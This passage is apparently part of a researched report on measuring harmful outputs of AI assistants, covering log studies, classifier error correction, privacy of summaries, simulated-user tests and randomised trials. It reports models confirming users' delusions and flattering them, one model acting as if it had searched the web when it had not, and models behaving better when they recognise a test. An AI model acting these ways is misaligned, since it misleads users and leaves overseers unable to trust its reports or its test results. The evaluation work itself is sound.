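Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to study 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up facts.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets Claude make moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
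- **Action distortion:** the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, and seems to follow its instructions word for word.

A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Finally, Clio grouped and summarised the behaviour found.

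Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. That was roughly 1,140 conversations in the sample. The severe rates for the other two were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

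The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An assistant that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it gave the same replies to the same messages.

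When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing with something the user already believed, and it rarely invented false information. This makes q, the counterfactual effect, hard to estimate. We can't tell from a transcript whether a man who already thinks his neighbours are spying on him would have kept thinking so whatever the assistant told him, or was close to dropping the idea.

The researchers found some signs that the potential had turned into real distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018%, they had done something that they later regretted or that did not reflect their values. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since most people who regret following Claude's advice won't return to the same chat to say so. But the figures could also be too high. The team had only a handful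 of real examples on which to test this classifier, and some of these users may have held the belief before they talked to Claude.

### The rise over time and the thumbs-up ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers could not use them to look for a trend. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

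The new models may have contributed, but the increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. People may have started to discuss personal problems more openly. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

People may also have changed which chats they rated. Suppose users rate 1,000 chats a month, including 400 to complain about basic mistakes and 50 that are potentially disempowering. If a better model prevents 300 of those mistakes, users rate only 700 chats. The potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%, although there are still 50 such chats.

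In the same data, users rated potentially disempowering chats above average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief, which suggests they had not realised it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that went against their values, which would fit with many of them regretting it.

Training models to get more high ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. So training on these scores might not make Claude more disempowering, but it probably wouldn't fix the problem either.

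### Rates per user and rates per conversation

OpenAI has published figures on ChatGPT users who may be in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October, gives each one both as a share of the people who use ChatGPT in a week and as a share of messages:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
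| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

If the same shares applied to a billion weekly users, 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

These figures measure how many users are in distress, not how often ChatGPT harms them. Many of these people would be ill or suicidal even if they had never used ChatGPT, and a good reply may help them. To get p, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI estimates that an update cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. It also reports that the new model met its standards in 91% of test conversations about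 self-harm and suicide. The company chose unusually difficult conversations for that test, so the other 9% can't be taken as the failure rate in real ones.

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because even someone in crisis sends many ordinary messages. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent an average of about 25 messages a week (17.5 billion messages from 700 million people). At that rate, a million users would send 25 million messages a week. About 700 of those users and 2,500 of those messages would show signs of psychosis or mania. That is an average of between three and four such messages for each of those 700 users.

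A rate per conversation can't tell us how many people a harm affects. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week, and one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful reply. If the harmful replies fall on users at random, about 1% of users get one in a given week, and about 41% get at least one in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^520 ≈ 0.41

But suppose one user in 1,000 gets harmful replies in every conversation and nobody else gets any. The rate per conversation is the same, but only 0.1% of users are ever affected. Wrong refund advice is probably closer to the first case, and delusions to the second.

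In the harm equation, N and p must use the same unit. Counting conversations works for refunds, but counting users makes more sense for delusions, because a person who has 50 conversations while deluded suffers only one breakdown. Sharma and colleagues could not count users because they looked at each conversation separately, so their 1,140 severe cases could have come from 1,140 people or far fewer.

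To measure a rate per user, a company would have to pick users at random and look at all their chats over some period. Picking chats at random gives more weight to people who chat a lot. Sampling by user is therefore more useful, but it is also more intrusive because linking one person's chats together reveals much more about them.

### Counting risky behaviour instead of harm

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for eight things an assistant might do that could plausibly lead to harm, instead of trying to judge harm itself. They argue that a company can't tell from a reply whether it harmed someone psychologically, because that depends on the person and the harm may take many conversations to develop. For example, an affectionate message might be harmless to one user but deepen another's isolation.

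In four of these, the assistant claims to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a body or to have had human experiences such as a childhood. In the others, it asks the user to keep talking for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

They built a two-stage detector, called a cascade. A simple classifier that needs very little compute checks every reply and picks out any that might contain one of the behaviours. They set it to pick out too many replies rather than too few, so that it would catch at least 90% of real cases. A large language model, the judge, then examines only those replies, and the cascade flags a reply if the judge also detects one of the behaviours. On real chats with few risky replies, this cut the use of the judge by about 97%.

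The researchers trained the classifier on 47,062 replies from several AI models, obtained mostly by trying to provoke the eight behaviours. They then tested the cascade on about 190 replies that a person had labelled. Averaged over the eight behaviours, its precision was 0.86 (86% of its flags were correct) and its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.76 (it missed about a quarter of the real cases). The judge alone had slightly higher recall (0.78) but lower precision (0.80).

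The team also ran the cascade on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models, and it flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies. On outside data, the researchers checked by hand only replies that a detector had flagged, so they could measure how many flags were correct but not how many cases the detectors missed. The share of replies that contained risky behaviour could therefore differ from 1.5%, and Akpinar and colleagues decline to estimate a population rate.

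The 1.5% may also be unreliable because the judge alone flagged only 0.4% of the WildChat replies. The cascade flags a reply only if the judge flags it too, so it should not flag more than the judge does. The paper does not explain the difference.

Detectors can also misread unfamiliar writing styles. When the team tested chats with Replika, a companion app, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Most of these contained role-play directions between asterisks, such as "*takes your hand*". It is debatable whether they should count, but a company that included them would report a far higher rate than one that did not.

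### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A classifier can do well in a test and still greatly overestimate the rate of harmful outputs in real conversations. Medical screening has the same problem. As OpenAI points out, if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from this kind of screening. It uses the classifier's sensitivity (the share of harmful chats it catches) and its specificity (the share of harmless chats it rightly passes). Flags come from two sources. Harmful chats make up a share p of the total, and the classifier catches some of them. Harmless chats make up the remaining 1 − p, and it wrongly flags some of those:

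flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain p gives:

flagged share = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

We can then solve for p:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a million conversations from the running example, in which 1,000 contain wrong refund advice, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.76. It catches 760 of the 1,000. The number of false flags depends on the specificity:

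| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Flagged share of all chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 760 | 9,990 | 93% | 1.075% |
| 0.999 | 760 | 999 | 57% | 0.176% |
| 0.9999 | 760 | 100 | 12% | 0.086% |

With a specificity of 0.99, the raw rate is more than ten times the true rate of 0.1%, and putting it into the harm equation would give $8.6 million a week instead of $800,000. Yet in a test where 20% of the chats were harmful, 95% of this classifier's flags would be correct. A precision of 0.86 on a test set with many risky replies is therefore weak evidence about precision in ordinary use.

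The formula recovers the true rate if we know the specificity exactly: (0.01075 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the company thinks the specificity is 0.991, the formula gives 0.23%, more than double the true rate. If it thinks 0.989, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity matters much less, since using 0.70 instead of 0.76 would give 0.109%.

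People would have to read roughly 950,000 harmless chats to measure a specificity of 0.99 precisely enough to estimate p to within about a quarter of its true value.

A cascade helps because a simple filter can rule out most conversations with little compute. Suppose only 10,000 of the million chats are about refunds, and the filter finds exactly those. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 then wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 harmless refund chats, or 90, compared with 9,990 without the filter. This raises the specificity for all million chats from 0.99 to better than 0.9999.

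The Claude study used a similar method, but false flags could still have distorted its results. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe for reality distortion, it would have produced about 1,100 false severe cases, nearly as many as the total number of severe cases the study found.

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with a person's on only 50 conversations. The two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. This doesn't rule out a false-flag rate of 1%, because even with no false flags in 50 typical chats, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 6%. Being within one level is also a generous standard, because a moderate chat rated as severe would meet it and still inflate the severe rate.

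Other errors lower the measured rate. In a separate test, the first-stage model wrongly discarded about 12% of the chats that had moderate or severe potential. Correcting for that would raise the 0.076% only to about 0.086%, so it matters less than the possible false flags. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. The study gives good evidence that severe conversations happen and are rare, but the true rate could be several times lower than 0.076%.

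### Checking flagged and unflagged chats by hand

A company can get around the problem of measuring specificity by having people check a random sample of the flagged chats and a separate random sample of the unflagged ones. The harmful-output rate is then:

p = flagged share × harmful share of flagged chats + unflagged share × harmful share of unflagged chats

Suppose the classifier with a specificity of 0.99 flags 10,750 of a million chats. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 71 harmful. That implies about 760 harmful chats among those flagged, with a 95% range of roughly 590 to 930. This part of the count takes little reviewing and is fairly precise.

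Harmful chats are harder to count among the unflagged ones. The classifier missed 240 out of 989,250, so reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged chats would probably find no harmful ones. Finding none is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or almost 3,000 missed chats. The company could therefore say only that the total number of harmful chats was between about 600 and 4,000.

It could narrow this range by using a second, less strict classifier to pick out unflagged chats that look slightly suspicious. Suppose this classifier picks out 50,000 chats, including 200 of the 240 harmful ones that the first classifier missed. Reviewers who read 5,000 of these would find about 20 harmful chats, and each would represent ten in that group. They would still need to read some of the remaining 939,250, in case both classifiers had missed the same kind of harm. If they read 10,000 of those and found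 nothing, they could be fairly confident that the rest contained no more than about 280 harmful chats.

The reviewers would read 16,000 chats in total. At two minutes each, this would take about 530 hours, which a large AI company could easily pay for.

The sample should come from many users and conversations. In chats from people with delusions, Akpinar and colleagues found that once an assistant had shown one of the risky behaviours, it was about four to seven times as likely as usual to show it again in its next reply. Ten replies from one conversation therefore provide less information than ten from separate conversations, and an analyst who ignored this would report too narrow an uncertainty range.

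Human reviewers make mistakes as well. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Refund advice should be easier to judge, but the reviewer has to look up the shop's policy and the local law, because a wrong reply can sound reasonable.

The biggest obstacle is that someone has to read private conversations. The Claude study avoided this by using chats that users had rated, with their permission, for its human checks. But people who rate a chat may differ from people who don't. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing classifiers on invented and public chats so that staff don't routinely read customers' conversations, but caution that classifiers may behave differently on real traffic.

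### Protecting the people in the logs

Even if nobody reads the chats, a published summary can reveal what someone wrote. To measure this risk in *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) created 3,000 artificial conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique phrases in many of them. A program grouped the chats by topic and summarised each group by quoting examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted details, 50 had at least one of those details in their summary.

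Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number or other planted detail. This stopped all the leaks but also reduced the number of published groups by 41%, from 54 to 32. The test was easy for the deletion program because it was set up to look for the kinds of details that had been planted. It would not catch a description such as "the only dentist in the village".

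Clio's summaries should be safer to publish than the chats themselves because they don't quote them at length. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed with invented medical chats that summaries from a Clio-style system can still reveal a person's illness to someone who already knows a few facts about them. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries it planned to publish, and the specialists failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider a determined enough attacker. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical.

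After the audit, the company said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. The higher minimum will protect people better, but it will also hide more of the rare harms that safety researchers want to find.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A system that uses it adds random noise to its results, so that they would look almost the same whether or not any one conversation was in the data. For any possible result:

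P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including a conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 25, it could make a result 72 billion times more likely, so the guarantee provides almost no protection. Many systems also allow a very small chance that the guarantee fails.

Differential privacy works well for counts but is hard to apply to written summaries, which is why Tamkin and colleagues did not use it in Clio. Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA, a similar system that does. Even with ε at 25, a weak privacy setting, between 15% and 51% of their guesses about people's illnesses were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. But URANIA's summaries are less useful and cover fewer topics. It also protects single conversations rather than people, so if someone mentions the same illness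 in ten chats, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 10 in the worst case, which is much weaker protection.

A simple count loses little accuracy even when the added noise protects users rather than single chats. Suppose Anthropic wanted to publish the number of severe reality-distortion chats, about 1,140, with an ε of 1. To protect single chats, it could add noise that would usually change the count by no more than 3. To protect users, it could include at most ten chats from each person and add ten times as much noise, usually changing the count by no more than 30, or under 3%. But if it broke the count down by country and topic, noise of that size would obscure the count for any group with only a few chats.

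## Testing models with simulated users before release

Conversation logs exist only once people have used a model, so any harm they reveal has already happened, and outsiders normally can't see them.

Simulated users help with both problems. A language model playing a person can talk to a model that the public has never used. Outside researchers can also run these tests if they have access to the model.

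### How a simulated conversation works

To test refund advice, an evaluator might write a scenario in which a shopper bought a coat 40 days ago, has lost the receipt and wants her money back. One model plays the shopper and sends the first message. The model under test replies, the shopper responds, and they continue for a set number of turns. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the advice was wrong. The judge is a classifier, so it makes the same kinds of errors as the classifiers that label real chats.

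Most safety tests only send the model a fixed prompt and score its one reply. Ibrahim and colleagues object that this misses anything that develops over a conversation, and cite research in which some models expressed human-like desires only after several turns. These tests also treat all users as the same, although a beginner and an expert may use an assistant very differently, and they don't measure how the model's replies affect people. Tests with several turns exist, but they often assume that the user has bad intentions, which makes them a poor guide to how ordinary shoppers come to harm.

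Ibrahim and colleagues propose building scenarios around what the user wants and how they work with the assistant, such as handing over a whole task or editing a draft together. Evaluators should also describe how a model's behaviour might change what someone believes or does, measure that change, and decide how much real people need to be involved. Simulated users are useful when a test could hurt volunteers, such as a study of teenagers who become attached to a chatbot. But a simulated user has no health or money to lose, so a simulation can't measure q, the counterfactual effect.

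### What recent tests found

Researchers can base test scenarios on reports of real harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 documented cases of suicide, psychosis and other severe outcomes that involved a chatbot. A language model varied these by the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one on four models. Of the replies their judge classified, 37% were labeled as making the user's situation worse.

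A larger test from MIT, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), covers everyday use as well as crises. It lists 809 behaviours, 460 desirable and 349 harmful. Each behaviour has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, which makes six versions per behaviour. Ten models each had a six-turn conversation in every version, for a total of 48,540 conversations (809 × 6 × 10). The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

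MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that models avoided harmful behaviour in only 34.9% of physical health tests, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medication without involving a doctor. A test of the first reply alone would have missed the problem in another conversation, where a model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer but told them to turn it down when they pressed for an answer.

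In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how the judge's safety scores change when it knows who is asking. They put health and finance questions, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, illness and isolation. The judge scored the same replies with and without the profiles, on a scale from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable people, the average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. For people with low vulnerability, it stayed about the same or rose.

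The researchers also tested whether users would get safer advice if they told the assistant about their circumstances. Including as many as five personal facts in each question raised the score for highly vulnerable people only to almost 4. The size of the drop is uncertain because no experts checked the judge's scores, and a judge that reads about someone's debts and illnesses may mark down almost any advice.

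Models can also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a simulated user kept pressing three small open models for harmful information. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% for the first reply to 38–61% for the sixth and 15–44% for the 51st, depending on the model and the request. The study used two requests and a user who never gave up, so it is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. However, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which simulated vulnerable people talking to nine chatbots, also found that risk usually built up over several turns.

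### Why a test score is not a harmful-output rate

The models in ImpactBench failed to avoid harmful behaviour in 46.9% of tests. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* warns that the scores are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The software instructs the simulated user to probe for failures, which is an efficient way to find faults but not how real users choose their questions. Reviewers thought that 70.9% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model.

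Reweighting corrects part of this. The evaluator measures the failure rate for each topic, multiplies it by that topic's share of real conversations and adds up the results:

p = (share₁ × failure rate₁) + (share₂ × failure rate₂) + …

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 simulated conversations on each of four topics and counts how many contain wrong consumer advice:

| Topic | Failure rate in the test | Share of real use | Contribution to p |
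|---|---|---|---|
| Returns and refunds | 6% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Bills and contracts | 2% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Other shopping questions | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Everything else | 0% | 95.5% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **0.10%** |

The plain average of the four failure rates is about 2.1%, while the reweighted rate is 0.1%, as in the running example. Using the plain average in the harm equation would give $17 million a week instead of $800,000.

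The table shows a rate of zero for "everything else", but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Because this topic makes up 95.5% of use, a rate that high would nearly quadruple the total. The evaluator would need many more tests on it, even though it looks the safest.

Reweighting by topic also can't correct for unrealistic conversations within a topic. If the simulated shoppers all argue with the assistant and most real shoppers don't, the 6% will still be too high. Vulnerable users may need their own weights, given what Kempermann and colleagues found. The shares of real use usually have to come from the company.

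A company can avoid choosing weights by starting from a random sample of its real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with what happened after release.

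When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of harmful content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

The method predicted the rates themselves less accurately. In the worst case, the researchers expected GPT-5.4 to misuse its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. For that model, assuming that every rate would match its predecessor's worked about as well overall.

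Real conversations also have the advantage that they rarely look like tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real chats, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real chats.

Outsiders can try the same method on the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, found that predictions made this way for three recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were much larger for faults that arise when a model uses tools or works on its own. Only OpenAI could run this check, because it required the company's private figures, and nobody knows whether WildChat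 works as well for other companies' assistants.

### Faults too rare for a test to catch

A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would occur 1,000 times a week in the running example. A test of 10,000 realistic prompts has only about a 1% chance of catching it, and an evaluator would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. If a 10,000-prompt test finds no cases of a fault, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 cases a week.

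In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring the chance that it will produce the harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of looking at a single reply. A prompt that nearly always gets a safe reply might still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. If the harmful output is one specific sentence, researchers can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise they have to generate many replies to every prompt, which takes a lot of computation.

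Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will tend to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a fairly regular way. They convert each probability P into a score:

score = −ln(−ln P)

They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. The points tend to fall near a straight line, as expected from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

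Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and estimates each one's probability of producing a harmful output. The tenth-highest probability, which marks the top 1% of prompts, is 1 in 10⁸, and the highest, which marks the top 0.1%, is 1 in 10⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when prompts become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of about 1 in 10², and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 10. The evaluator could then expect a real user to find a prompt that produces the harmful output one time in ten, even though the highest probability in the test was 1 in 10,000.

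The researchers tested this method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safe. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

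The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, which will not be true if people start using the assistant in new ways. It also relies on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can shift the forecast a lot. The researchers never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas going from 10,000 prompts to a billion conversations would be a factor of 100,000.

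Because p depends on the average over all prompts, even a good forecast of the worst prompt doesn't give it. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a harmful output would appear at least once among many prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. For rare faults, Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then reweighting the results.

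### How closely simulated users match real ones

The most direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to carry out 165 tasks with an AI assistant, such as changing a flight or returning an order. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to real people. Comparing separate groups of people with each other gave a score of 92.7.

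The simulators were too polite and too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once. When the assistant made a mistake, they calmly tried something else, where a person might write "This is ridiculous".

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. An evaluator who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would therefore measure a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of about 40%. ImpactBench probably overestimates failures, because its simulated users try to make the model fail. Without a comparison with real people, an evaluator can't tell whether a simulated failure rate is too high or too low.

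More capable models may not solve this, since Zhou and colleagues found that they were not reliably better at playing customers. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits improved but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Other studies are more positive. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in tests of AI assistants. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated those whose replies followed a map of linked thoughts, feelings and behaviours as the most authentic. ImpactBench's reviewers rated 81.4% of the conversations they sampled as realistic.

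Each simulated conversation can seem realistic even if the set as a whole is not. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulated users with people in 1,000 real conversations, warns that judging conversations one at a time can miss this problem. For example, a test with a thousand believable customers would give the wrong failure rate if all of them were polite. Simulators may be least accurate for the people most at risk. Research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite found that simulators portray marginalised groups in a flat and misleading way.

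Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for most testing and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every topic and includes easy and hard cases. Even the tests with people may not fully match ordinary use, because the people in their study were playing customers from written instructions, and someone trying to recover her own money might be less patient.

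## Measuring effects on people: randomised trials and natural experiments

Simulated patients can be as unrealistic as simulated customers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use anything they normally would. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they knew.

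The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, and only about 43% of all answers to that question were right.

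People often left out important symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Even when a chatbot did mention one, many people did not include it in their answer. Language models playing the patients scored better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real people's results.

The chatbots missed the condition in about 30% of conversations, but that failure rate doesn't measure whether people would have done better without a chatbot. Compared with web search, the chatbots had close to zero effect on people's choice of care, though with samples this size the true effect could have been about 5 percentage points in either direction. The participants were not ill, and the models are now old, so the result may not hold for patients using a current assistant.

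Estimating q requires a comparison group like this one. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

### Chatbots and loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people who talked to a chatbot every day became less lonely, but so did the control group. A before-and-after comparison without that group would have overstated the chatbot's effect.

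A larger trial by MIT and OpenAI had no group without a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025) report that 2,539 people joined and 981 finished.

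On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, but they chose how much to use it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

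The trial also found that voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because voice itself made people spend longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text). Someone who chats for six minutes a day is typical among voice users but unusually keen among text users. Matching people on time therefore compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

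Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a warmer chatbot affects people differently from a colder one. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to make it more or less friendly. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions every weekday.

The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.05. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how much people differ from each other.) But people who talked to the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended.

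For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which gives a q of 1/23, or about 0.04. Whether this change is a harm in itself is debatable. The comparison also exaggerates the choice that users normally face, since Kirk and colleagues found that the typical model released in 2025 was between the neutral version and the moderately warm one.

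Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. That group also saw more people in person, with no significant change in working hours. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

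This is compatible with the result from Kirk and colleagues, who compared warm chatbots with cold ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared having an assistant with not having one. An assistant with any tone may replace contact with other people, for example when someone asks it for a recipe instead of phoning their mother.

The result is still fairly weak. Participants knew which group they were in, and anyone who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have answered accordingly. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, which stood to earn a much larger bonus. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. It found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

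Chatbots can also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found, in a six-week trial of a wellbeing app for students, that the group with the app had positive feelings 0.33 SD higher by the end and a faster fall in loneliness. The app encouraged students to do things such as thank people they knew, so these results may be weak evidence about the effects of a general assistant.

Few trials last longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, but only 439 of the original 1,182 took part in the second survey. Nobody assigned them to use the app or stay off it, so the study has the same problem as the comparison of heavy and light ChatGPT users.

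### Flattering advice

Trials of flattering chatbots have found larger effects, mostly on what people say they will do. In the main experiment of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half talked to one that did not flatter them.

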